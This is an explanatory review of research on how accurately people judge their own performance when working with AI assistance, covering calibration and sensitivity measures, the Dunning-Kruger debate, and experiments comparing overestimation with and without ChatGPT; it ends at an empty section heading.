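# Do people know how well they performed with AI assistance?

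## What is a person judging when they judge their work with AI?

People who use AI for work or study have to judge whether an answer is right, whether a draft is ready to send to a client, and whether the tool was worth using. Psychologists treat these judgements as part of metacognition, which is judging and directing one's own thinking. They knew long before chatbots existed that people make mistakes in metacognition even when working alone. Researchers now also study what happens to these judgements when an AI does part of the thinking.

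People who judge their work with AI could be judging several different things. Suppose an analyst writes a market report in an afternoon with a chatbot's help, and when a manager asks how good it is, the analyst says, "Pretty good." The analyst may mean the report itself, which is the joint performance of analyst and chatbot. They may instead be judging how often the chatbot's figures and summaries turn out to be right, or how much time they saved, since the same report used to take two days. Or they may be judging their own unaided skill, including what they now understand of this market and what they could write without the chatbot.

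Each of these judgments takes different evidence to check. A second expert can grade the quality of the report, and an engineer can measure how well the chatbot does alone by running it on a few hundred similar questions. To measure the time saved, someone has to time the work and compare it with how long the job takes people without AI. Measuring unaided skill takes a test without the chatbot, which hardly any workplace gives.

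### Right about one thing, wrong about another

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked the same people three of these questions. Their 246 participants solved 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT open beside each problem. Afterwards they believed they had solved 16.5 on average, but they had solved about 13. They believed the AI would have solved 17.7 on its own, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. They guessed they would have solved 11.6 without AI. The participants did not take the test without AI, but a separate sample of 3,543 people who did averaged 9.5.

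So all three guesses look too high, by roughly three and a half, four and two problems. Participants also thought the AI alone would do slightly better than they had done with it, and they got that order right. Unaided people overrate themselves on this test as well, so the numbers do not yet show that AI caused the overestimates. The model was also a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Current models are far stronger, and a guess of 16.5 might well have been too low with a model that solved nearly every problem.

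People can overestimate how much time or effort AI saves them by misjudging either the work with AI or the work without it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, had one group of people predict how long some small tasks would take (adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist) and timed other people doing them. The predictions for working without AI were close, 99 seconds against an actual 94. For working with AI, people predicted 43 seconds, but the tasks took 86. Predictions of mental effort, on a seven-point scale, were accurate for working with AI (1.76 predicted, 1.74 reported) but too high for working alone (2.66 against 2.36). People therefore overestimated the savings in both time and effort. Because different people did the predicting and the working, these are errors of group averages, and some individuals may have judged well.

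People can also judge their AI-assisted work correctly but misjudge what they could do without AI. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs meant to make students think, using 85 participants and two learning tasks. People who used the standard chatbot felt strongly that they had understood the material, but their measured learning was the lowest. The analyst could likewise be right that the report is good but wrong to think they now know the market.

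### Confidence, calibration and sensitivity

Suppose an analyst's report contains 20 factual claims. If the analyst says 17 of them are right, that is a self-estimate of performance on the whole task. If only 14 are right, the analyst has overestimated by three. A confidence rating is how certain the analyst is that a single claim, such as a growth figure, is correct.

With a set of confidence ratings, researchers can look at two properties that people easily confuse. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who reports 75% confidence over many questions and is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct. Sensitivity is how well the ratings separate the right answers from the wrong ones, whatever their average level. (Other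 authors write "bias" for errors of calibration and "resolution" or "discrimination" for sensitivity.)

An analyst who is 70% confident in each of 20 claims, 14 of which are right, has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, because the ratings don't help anyone find the six errors. A colleague who gives 99% to the right claims and 95% to the wrong ones is badly overconfident, but anyone who rechecks the lower-rated claims will find every error. The colleague's ratings are therefore more useful for deciding what to check.

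Fernandes and colleagues asked people working on the law school problems to rate their confidence after each answer, on a slider from "unsure" (0) to "certain" (100). The average rating was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. A slider with those labels is not quite a probability scale, so an 82 need not mean "82% likely". The five-point gap is more worrying than the high ratings themselves, because the ratings would have given people little help in choosing which answers to recheck.

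*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that learners misjudged their scores but had some idea of where their errors were. The 704 learners predicted their scores on a six-item final test, and every group underestimated its score on average. Those who had worked without AI underestimated by 0.9 of an item and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.5, but the difference between groups was small enough to be due to chance. In every group, learners' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

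### The cues people judge by

According to a common explanation in psychology, which *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* summarises, people misjudge work they have just done because they cannot observe the quality of their thinking directly and instead infer it from cues. One cue is effort, as people trust an answer less the longer it takes. Another is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, which makes the answer feel right. People also rely on how difficult the problem seems and on any feedback they get.

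These cues are often decent guides, because easy questions tend to get quick answers, but they also mislead people who are working without AI. Fleming's (2023) review, *Metacognition and Confidence*, describes experiments in which a larger font made people more confident that they would recall a word but did not change how well they recalled it. Difficulty also distorts confidence. *The Impact of Item Difficulty on Judgment of Confidence* describes the hard-easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on hard items and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones.

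AI changes where the cues come from. An analyst who struggled for half a day with a paragraph on import tariffs would have known it was unreliable. A chatbot writes the paragraph in seconds, and even if it is wrong, it reads as smoothly as the ones the chatbot gets right. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the result as a loss of the difficulty signals that normally prompt people to check. The finished work used to be a cue as well. Koch (2026) points out in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that a novice's essay used to read like one, but with AI it may not. Koch uses the term "decoupling" to mean that output, understanding and self-assessment no longer track one another.

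The direct evidence on fluency predates chatbots. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) cite two experiments. In one, people judged answers as more correct merely because the answers appeared sooner after the problem. In the other, faster online search made people more confident that they would remember what they had found. The paper hypothesizes that quick, long, polished output from generative AI could similarly inflate people's confidence in the text and in their own ability to evaluate it.

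People also get less feedback on open-ended work. A market report has no answer key, unlike a logic problem, so the analyst may never learn which claims were wrong. Tankelevitch and colleagues add that generative AI makes subtle errors that a human would not. An analyst who has spent years catching junior colleagues' mistakes has practised on different kinds of errors.

To judge their unaided skill from work done with AI, people also have to subtract the AI's share, and they are poor at remembering what it was. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants who had created ideas and texts with and without AI often misattributed them later. They also overrated how well they remembered, by 12% for the ideas and 6% for the texts developed from them. In *Harder Than You Think*, a set of eight experiments with 2,440 people, participants judged themselves more accurately when outside help arrived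 after a delay, or when they had to choose actively to get it. This may be because a delay lets people make their own attempt, and see how it goes, before the help makes that harder to see.

The harm from mistaking access to information for knowledge of it depends on the job. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of how doctors assess themselves, notes that several studies found people making this mistake, though the finding has not always replicated. It reasonably adds that the mistake is fairly harmless if the doctor will have the same reference tools at work. The same is true for an analyst who will always have the chatbot, at least as long as the analyst can catch its errors.

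### The person's calibration, the model's calibration, and trust

An AI model's calibration is separate from its user's. An image classifier that gives 90% confidence to a set of predictions is well calibrated on them if nine in ten are right. The user can be badly calibrated even when the model is well calibrated, and vice versa.

The two can even conflict. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous ones. They trained with feedback, practised while seeing an AI's predictions, and then took a test alone. Everyone saw predictions from the same model, which was right 94% of the time, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy, and the third saw only its verdicts.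 By the final test, calibration error had fallen by about a third in the group that saw the original probabilities and did not change in the other two.

A model that is right 94% of the time should show high confidence. The novices were right about 70% of the time but already expressed high confidence, with almost half of their answers at 10% or below or at 90% or above. An accurate display of the model's confidence therefore gave them no reason to lower their own.

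Chatbot users also may not see the model's best estimate of its own accuracy. Steyvers and Peters report that language models tend to be overconfident when they express their certainty in words, and that the probabilities computed inside the model track its accuracy better than the words users see.

Trust is a person's belief about the AI, whereas metacognition concerns the person's own thinking. Reliance is how far the person follows the AI's answers. More trust does not necessarily lead to more reliance. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted chess in which players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not.

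*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. People who were more confident in themselves before a task gave more complete answers, and seeing the AI's advice did not weaken this link. Confidence in the AI beforehand was not linked to performance. The self-confidence result shows that AI help does not always impair self-knowledge. The paper calls its participants calibrated on this basis, which is a little generous, because a positive link between confidence and performance is closer to sensitivity and leaves open whether people were too confident overall.

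### Errors in both directions

Overconfidence leads to different mistakes depending on what a person overrates. An analyst who overrates the report will skip the checks and send it out with its errors, while one who overrates their own skill may reject good advice from the AI. Koch summarises a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on the AI too little.

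Underconfidence can also lead to mistakes. Tankelevitch and colleagues review studies in which people with low confidence in their abilities handed more of the work to outside aids, even after the researchers accounted for their actual ability. For the analyst, that would mean giving up a correct figure because the chatbot produced a different one. Making people less sure of themselves would therefore prevent some mistakes but cause others.

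### Where the questions come from

Experimenters were collecting confidence ratings long before anyone used the word metacognition. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) quotes an early experimenter, Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally rose together but confidence was "not a reliable index of accuracy". In the 1970s, psychologists such as Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff turned calibration into a research field by asking people for probabilities and counting how often they were right. Late in that decade, John Flavell, who studied how children become aware of their own thinking, popularised the term metacognition.

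The best-known result came in 1999, when Justin Kruger and David Dunning compared people's scores with where they thought they stood among their peers. The bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high, according to the summary in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026). The Dunning-Kruger pattern is that the weakest people overestimate themselves the most, not that they rate themselves highest. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same skill to do a task well and to recognise good work. Statisticians still argue over how much of the pattern is an artefact. If the explanation is even partly right, it matters for AI use, because AI can do a task for people without making them better at judging the result.

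Tankelevitch and colleagues applied this research to generative AI in a 2024 paper for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They compared the user to a manager with a team, who must know what they want, divide it into tasks, decide what to delegate and assess what comes back. They drew on user studies of generative tools, such as coding assistants, to discuss prompting and fitting AI into daily work, but for self-confidence they relied mostly on studies of older kinds of AI, web search and memory. They wrote that research measuring and manipulating users' self-confidence with generative AI was still missing.

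## How is the accuracy of self-assessment measured?

Researchers can measure the accuracy of self-assessment in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the result. Suppose three people each answer ten questions with an AI's help, and each gets seven right. After each answer, they state the chance that it is correct. A says 90% every time. B says 95% on the seven right answers and 80% on the three wrong ones. C says 70% every time.

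| Person | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 points | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | +20.5 points | 0.275 | 1 | 0.194 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

B is overconfident, but B's three lowest ratings are for the three wrong answers, so B can tell which answers to check. A is equally overconfident, and A's ratings don't help identify errors. C's ratings don't either, even though C is perfectly calibrated.

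### Errors in the total

The simplest measure needs one number from each person:

overestimation = self-estimate − actual score

With confidence ratings, the equivalent is mean confidence minus the share of answers that were right. Either version detects a lean in one direction. Averaged over a group, though, it can hide large errors. If one person overestimates by four and another underestimates by four, the mean is zero. Researchers therefore also report the absolute error, which drops the sign:

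absolute error = |self-estimate − actual score|

The same two people now average an error of four, but that figure doesn't show whether the group was too confident or too modest. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) also points out that a small absolute error may reflect good insight or just a lucky guess. Neither measure takes into account which answers were wrong, which is why A and B differ by half a point.

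### The calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal. C's curve is a single point on the diagonal. A's is a single point below it, at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy. B's curve has two points, because the answers B rated 95% were all right and the answers B rated 80% were all wrong. B was therefore underconfident by 5 percentage points on most answers and overconfident by 80 on a few, a difference that can't be seen in B's average overconfidence of 20.5 percentage points.

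Expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

B's error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.275, the worst of the three. This figure depends on how the researcher groups the ratings. If the researcher puts every rating from 80% to 100% into one group, B's error falls to 0.205, although B's ratings have not changed.

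The measure is also reliable only with many answers. Someone perfectly calibrated who rates ten answers at 70% will often get five or nine of them right by chance. The formula ignores whether confidence was too high or too low, so these chance gaps mostly add up instead of cancelling, and a short test makes well-calibrated people look less well calibrated than they are.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

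Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A person gets the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe, so researchers can pay participants by it without tempting them to exaggerate. Both calibration and sensitivity affect it, and for answers grouped by identical ratings it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy on the curve. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times the error rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

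A's Brier score is 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25, B's is 0.194 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.194, and C's is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. B's calibration term is nearly five times A's, but B has the lowest, and therefore best, score because B's ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. The total alone doesn't show this, so a study that reports a Brier score should also report its three terms.

If an AI assistant raises accuracy from 70% to 95%, the uncertainty term falls from 0.21 to about 0.05. The assisted group's Brier score can then improve a lot even if its members are no better at telling when they are right.

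### AUROC

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer got the higher rating + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. B wins all of them. A and C tie on all of them, which gives 0.5. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The curve in question, as *HMeta-d* describes it, comes from accumulating the ratings of right and wrong answers separately, level by level, and plotting one against the other.)

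AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If B had said 40% and 20% instead of 95% and 80%, AUROC would still be 1, so it can't show whether someone is too confident overall. *The future of metacognition research* therefore calls it a bias-free summary. This holds for the formula, but slightly less well when people use a scale with four or six steps, because shifting all their ratings upward merges some that used to differ. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, shifted people's ratings up or down in this way and found a moderate effect on AUROC.

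Rahnev tested 17 measures on six large datasets, all from two-choice visual tasks such as judging which letter is more frequent in a display. AUROC rose by more than two standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest. It was also unreliable on short tests. When Rahnev computed the measures twice, once from the odd trials and once from the even trials, the two results correlated at only 0.42 on average with 50 trials but at 0.86 with 100.

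Many AI studies ask far fewer questions than that. In the law school experiment, Fernandes and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.62 over 20 problems and described the 36 people at or below 0.5 as no better than random. The group average is informative, but individual values hardly are, because with about 13 right and 7 wrong answers each, chance alone moves a person's AUROC by roughly 0.14 in either direction. Quite a few people would score below 0.5 even if everyone's true AUROC were 0.62.

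### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Because AUROC depends on how well people do the task, psychologists looked for a measure that would separate good self-monitoring from good performance. The usual one comes from signal detection theory, which treats a decision as picking a signal out of noise. Suppose an analyst has to mark claims as true or false. Performance is

d′ = z(share of true claims marked true) − z(share of false claims marked true)

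where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. An analyst who marks 84% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones as true has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

Now take the analyst's confidence ratings and imagine an ideal observer, whose ratings use all the information that went into the answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ this observer would need in order to separate right from wrong answers as well as the analyst does. If it is 1.5, then

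M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′ = 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75

Loosely, the confidence ratings also reflected three quarters of the information behind the answers. Meta-d′ alone also measures sensitivity, while the M-ratio measures efficiency, which is how well people judge their answers given the information they had.

In Rahnev's tests, the M-ratio barely changed with difficulty, and no other measure was clearly better. But when performance is near chance, calculating the ratio means dividing by a number close to zero, so McIntosh and colleagues had to discard six extreme values from 151 people. Results from different days correlated at only 0.42, even when Rahnev used 400 trials a day. Like most of these measures, the M-ratio was built for two-choice tasks, and the law school problems have five options. It also doesn't measure how confident people are overall. Rahnev warns that a value under 1 doesn't necessarily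 show that information was lost before the confidence judgment, since mixing easy and hard questions can distort the ratio.

AI assistance also makes the M-ratio harder to interpret. An analyst who copies an accurate chatbot's verdicts will have a high d′ without having weighed any evidence, which leaves them little basis for their confidence ratings. Their M-ratio will therefore be low, but this could reflect how much they relied on the chatbot rather than a poor ability to judge their own thinking.

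### One estimate or many ratings

An estimate of the total score is quick to collect, and "17 of 20" means the same to everyone. But it doesn't show why someone misjudged their score. A person who guesses 17 and scores 13 may have missed four particular mistakes, or may have a high opinion of themselves in general. Asking people how sure they are after each answer can distinguish these explanations, but it interrupts the work and may make people more careful.

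Collecting both a confidence rating for each answer and an estimate of the total score lets researchers check one against the other. In the law school experiment, the slider ratings averaged about 81 out of 100. Read as probabilities, those ratings imply roughly 16 right answers, close to the average of 16.5 that people estimated afterwards. Only the ratings can show whether people knew which of their answers were more likely to be wrong.

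Researchers can ask people to estimate their performance before or after a task. Beforehand, people can only go by what they expect of themselves and the tool, but these expectations are worth measuring because people use them to decide whether to use the tool. Afterwards, they can also consider how the work went. Fernandes and colleagues asked at both points and found that working through 20 problems did not correct people's expectations. The average estimate rose from 16.0 to 16.5, slightly further from the true score of about 13. Researchers can't detect this if they ask only afterwards, but if they also ask beforehand, people may stick to the number they have already given.

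The same people can appear overconfident when they estimate their score but accurate when they estimate their rank. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, ran the law test without AI that Fernandes and colleagues later used for comparison. On average, participants estimated that they had 10.9 correct answers when they had 9.5, but they placed themselves at the 52nd percentile, close to the true group average of about 50. Ranking yourself requires guessing how others did, and these participants thought the problems were about as hard for everyone else as for themselves.

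Ranks are a worse measure of self-assessment accuracy when everyone has the same AI, because scores bunch together. Among participants who took the law test with AI, 59 scored exactly 14 and 55 scored exactly 15. One more right answer could move someone past a quarter of the group, so an error of 25 percentile points can amount to a single logic problem.

### Letting people decline to answer

Researchers can measure confidence from people's behavior by letting them withhold answers. A right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k ÷ (k + 1).

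With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, so A, B and C all answer everything and score four. A penalty of three raises the threshold to 75%. A and B still answer everything and score −2, while C declines every question and scores zero. At a penalty of five, the threshold is 83%. A still answers everything and scores −8, C again scores zero, and B withholds only the three wrong answers and scores seven. C's calibration is therefore worth more than B's sensitivity at a penalty of three, but less at a penalty of five.

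Letting people withhold answers resembles an analyst's choice about whether to leave a doubtful growth figure out of a report, and it doesn't require anyone to think in percentages. But it mixes confidence with attitudes to risk, as a cautious person may withhold an answer they are fairly sure of. Each choice also shows only whether a person's confidence is above or below one threshold. And unless the researcher asks for the withheld answers afterwards, nobody learns whether withholding them was wise.

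### Comparing people with and without AI

The commonest trap is to measure only the people who had AI. Jansen and colleagues' participants overestimated themselves by 1.4 problems with no AI anywhere near them, and a researcher has to subtract that kind of error:

effect of AI = overestimation with AI − overestimation without AI

Taking the figure for unaided work from older research is better than having none, but the groups may differ in more than their use of AI. Jansen and colleagues recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Fernandes and colleagues recruited on Prolific several years later, and their question began with the words "Using the AI". In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own unaided control group. Another solution is to have each person work both with and without AI, as in *The AI Memory Gap*. This removes differences between people, though habits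 from one condition can carry over into the other.

Overconfidence shrinks as a task gets easier, which is called the hard-easy effect. AI makes the task easier, so AI help alone should change measured overconfidence, even in a study with a proper control group. Suppose people have only a vague sense of how they did and estimate a score halfway between their true score and 12 out of 20. Someone who scores 8 alone will estimate 10, which is two too many. With AI, the same person scores 16 and estimates 14, which is two too few, even though they judge their score in the same way.

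If overestimation shrinks with AI, researchers therefore can't conclude that people have become better at judging themselves. If it stays the same or grows, something must be counteracting the hard-easy effect. The default estimate may have risen, for example. If people expect AI to help a lot and now estimate halfway between their actual score and 19, someone who scores 16 will estimate 17.5. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the assisted group harder questions so that both groups score about the same, but then the groups are no longer doing the same task.

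It isn't obvious what AUROC an AI-assisted group should have, so equal values with and without AI are hard to interpret. AUROC rose strongly on Rahnev's easier tasks, but a clearer picture makes a task easier by giving the viewer better evidence for both the answer and the confidence rating. When a chatbot supplies the answer, the score goes up but the person may have no more evidence than before, so AUROC may not rise.

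Scores also have a maximum, so a person who gets 20 out of 20 cannot overestimate their score. As assistants approach perfect scores, the only possible error is to guess too low, and average overestimation will fall below zero regardless of how people judge their performance. Self-estimates have the same maximum, so Fernandes and colleagues treated an estimate of 20 in their statistical model as possibly representing a higher estimate.

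AUROC can't be calculated for someone with a perfect score, because it compares confidence in right and wrong answers and they have no wrong ones. Excluding these people removes the best performers, and a better AI means more people are excluded. (Rahnev excluded anyone above 95% or below 60% accuracy because their values are unstable.) Pooling everyone's answers avoids this problem but creates an error. Suppose one person is 90% confident in each of ten answers and gets nine right, while another is 60% confident in each of ten and gets six right. Each has an AUROC of 0.5, because their ratings don't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Pooling their answers gives an AUROC of 0.70, because the more confident person was also more accurate.

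AUROC can be used with slider ratings that are not probabilities because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Calibration error and the Brier score, however, require treating a rating of 80 as an 80% chance of being right. A blind guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time, but on the law school slider one person might rate a guess at 0 and another at 50.

A rating scale can make people who are only guessing look overconfident. McIntosh and colleagues used a scale from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). Their weakest participants got barely more than half of the two-choice puzzles right but gave an average rating of about 2.3. The best participants gave much the same rating to the puzzles they got wrong, so people apparently use ratings in that range to mean "I don't know", perhaps because they read a 1 as being sure the answer is wrong. Asking for a percentage,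 and telling people what a blind guess would score, avoids most of this problem.

### Is the Dunning-Kruger pattern real?

The Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves, is disputed because random data can produce it too. To show the pattern, researchers usually split people into quarters by test score and plot each quarter's average self-assessment beside its actual result. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* describes a simulation in which researchers gave 1,154 fictional people a random test score and a random self-assessed rank. The bottom quarter's actual percentile rank averages 12.5, but its self-assessed rank averages about 50, so it seems to overestimate itself by about 37 points. The top quarter seems to underestimate itself by as much.

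In the simulated data, self-assessments are random, so people don't know how they did, and the low scorers do overestimate their performance. But the data don't include the effect Kruger and Dunning proposed, that weak performers are worse at judging themselves than strong ones. The plot looks the same with or without that effect, so it can't be evidence for it.

Luck on the test explains part of why low scorers seem to overestimate themselves. The bottom quarter includes some people who usually do better but had a bad day. Their self-estimates reflect how they usually do, so they look too high. This is regression to the mean, and it happens because the same unlucky score is used both to put people in the bottom group and to judge their estimates. Limits on scores also skew low scorers' errors toward overestimation, because someone who scores near zero has hardly any room to guess too low.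 *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) develops this idea.

McIntosh and colleagues measured skill and estimation error on separate puzzles, so that luck on one set couldn't affect both measures. They ranked 151 students and graduates on 48 puzzles and measured their estimation errors on 90 others. Less skilled people still overestimated more, with correlations of −0.57 between skill and overestimation of rank and −0.43 between skill and overestimation of score, so luck doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the same pattern would appear if people had only a vague sense of how they did and guessed closer to a common default. For example, if everyone guessed halfway between their score and 12, people who scored 8 would overestimate by two and people who scored 16 would underestimate by two, so the weaker performers would be no worse at judging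 their scores.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed tests to distinguish between the explanations. If weaker performers judge themselves less accurately, their self-assessments should scatter more widely around the trend, and the trend should be curved. Neither pattern appeared among 929 adults who rated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test. They concluded that the effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier studies reported.

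Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, thinks Gignac and Zajenkowski's null result probably comes from how they converted the ratings. Participants compared themselves with other people by marking one of 25 boxes, which the researchers converted to IQ points in equal steps from 40 to 160. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which is the 99th percentile. Someone who marks box 20 more likely means that they are ahead of about 80% of people, which is an IQ of roughly 112. The conversion would have exaggerated the errors of people at the top and shrunk those of people at the bottom, hiding the difference the test was meant to detect. Hiller admits not having tested what participants meant, but the objection is still serious. As in the slider problem, the researchers may have treated a rating as a quantity it doesn't represent.

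Jansen and colleagues make the main case that something real is left. They modelled a person who starts with a belief about their own ability, checks each answer, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The check is fallible, with a probability ε of being mistaken about whether an answer is right:

P(believes the answer is right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × P(wrong)

where P(right) = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^(β − θ)). Here θ is the person's ability as they see it, β is the difficulty of the question, and g is the chance of a lucky guess, one in five on this test. When ε is the same for everyone, prior beliefs alone already make low scorers overestimate and high scorers underestimate. In the rival version ε falls as the score rises:

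ε = ε₀ − α × share of answers right

The version with a falling ε fitted the data clearly better than the other version on both the logic test and a grammar test with 3,515 people. The trends were also curved, contrary to what Gignac and Zajenkowski found. But ε, the chance of misjudging one of your own answers, differs only modestly between low and high scorers. On the logic test it falls from 0.5, the same as a coin flip, for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score, so in this model even the best performers misjudge about a third of their answers. Between a person who got 5 right and one who got 15 right, it falls only from 0.46 to 0.39.

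There are also two weaknesses. The model uses the observed score to represent ability, although luck affects that score. And the two versions differ most at the extremes, where even samples this large contain few people.

McIntosh and colleagues measured directly how well people judged their own answers, using confidence ratings on each puzzle. Weaker performers had lower meta-d′, meaning they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But their M-ratios, which adjust meta-d′ for performance on the task, were no lower, and they were less confident than strong performers. When the researchers split the Dunning-Kruger pattern into contributions from performance and metacognition, performance accounted for all of it, and metacognition had a weak effect in the opposite direction.

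The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Jansen and colleagues' ε is a kind of sensitivity, and both studies found less sensitivity in people who do worse. This is to be expected, because someone who knows little about a subject has little to check an answer against. The studies disagree on whether this poorer checking is why weak performers overestimate themselves. McIntosh and colleagues tested this better because they measured skill, performance and confidence separately, although they did so with one kind of puzzle and mostly at one university.

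Newer findings conflict. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, had 383 students judge each answer on a 20-item English test and then estimate their total. Low performers were highly confident in their right and wrong answers alike, which supports Kruger and Dunning. But the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* reports that Chris Dawson and David de Meza found the most able people to be the most overconfident. They reanalysed large replication datasets and allowed for randomness in both scores and estimates.

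AI help narrows the range of scores, which can make the tendency of low scorers to overestimate themselves and high scorers to underestimate themselves look weaker, even if people are no better at judging their own work. For example, if people estimate their scores as halfway between their actual score and 12, a group with scores from 8 to 16 will have errors from +2 to −2. If another group estimates in the same way but has scores from 12 to 16, its errors will run from 0 to −2, which is half the range.

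## Do people overestimate themselves more with AI than without it?

The best evidence so far suggests that they don't. In a second experiment on the law school problems, Fernandes and colleagues added an unaided control group, and people overestimated their scores by nearly four problems out of 20 with or without ChatGPT. That is an average from one test and one model, and another experiment found that AI made people's confidence less accurate. Most people will have heard instead that this research shows using AI makes people overconfident.

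### The first experiment

The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published the two experiments in October 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. The preprint has the detailed figures. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) gives the same sample sizes and rounded scores for the journal version.

The 246 people in the first experiment had a button for copying each problem into ChatGPT and had to send at least one prompt per problem. On average, they scored 12.98 out of 20 but estimated that they had scored 16.50, even though nobody scored more than 16.

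Participants may have overestimated their own scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT. They guessed that it would have solved 17.74 problems on its own, about four more than it did. When describing how they used it, 145 of the 246 participants reported more or less pasting in every problem and copying out every answer. Someone who works this way has little performance of their own to judge, so if they believe ChatGPT gets nearly 18 problems right, it is reasonable for them to guess 16.5 for themselves. If this explanation is right, the people who most overrated ChatGPT should also have most overrated their own scores, but Fernandes and colleagues don't report whether they did.

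The average estimate of 17.74 is probably a bit too high. The reported standard deviation is 8.65, but answers between 0 and 20 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 6.3, so a few people must have typed impossible numbers, perhaps percentages. Without them, the average would probably be nearer 17, which is still an overestimate of more than three problems.

If trust in ChatGPT drives the overestimation, people who used it only to check answers they had already worked out should have overestimated less. The preprint lists 53 such people, who on average estimated their score at 16.0 but scored 10.5. If correct, those figures would refute the explanation. But the table's scores for the different kinds of user average 12.5 rather than the overall 12.98, so it contains an error and is weak evidence.

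### The second experiment

Fernandes and colleagues then recruited 500 more people, half to work with ChatGPT and half without it. They promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately, in case people in the first experiment hadn't bothered to keep track. They eventually paid the 50 pence bonus to everybody. After exclusions, 245 people remained in the group with AI and 207 in the group without.

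| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average self-estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People greatly overestimated their scores both with and without ChatGPT, and by about the same amount. Using ChatGPT raised their scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates of those scores by 3.5.

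The preprint does not directly test the difference in overestimation, but its averages and *t* statistics are enough to calculate it. Overestimation was about 0.1 of a problem lower with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 lower to 0.7 higher. An effect of two problems, which the first experiment seemed to show, is well outside that range.

Sensitivity was also equally poor in both groups. By a similar calculation, the difference in AUROC was 0.01, with an interval from about −0.01 to +0.03.

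The bonus didn't help. People with AI overestimated by 3.8 problems when they expected money for accuracy and by 3.5 when they didn't.

### Where the popular claim comes from

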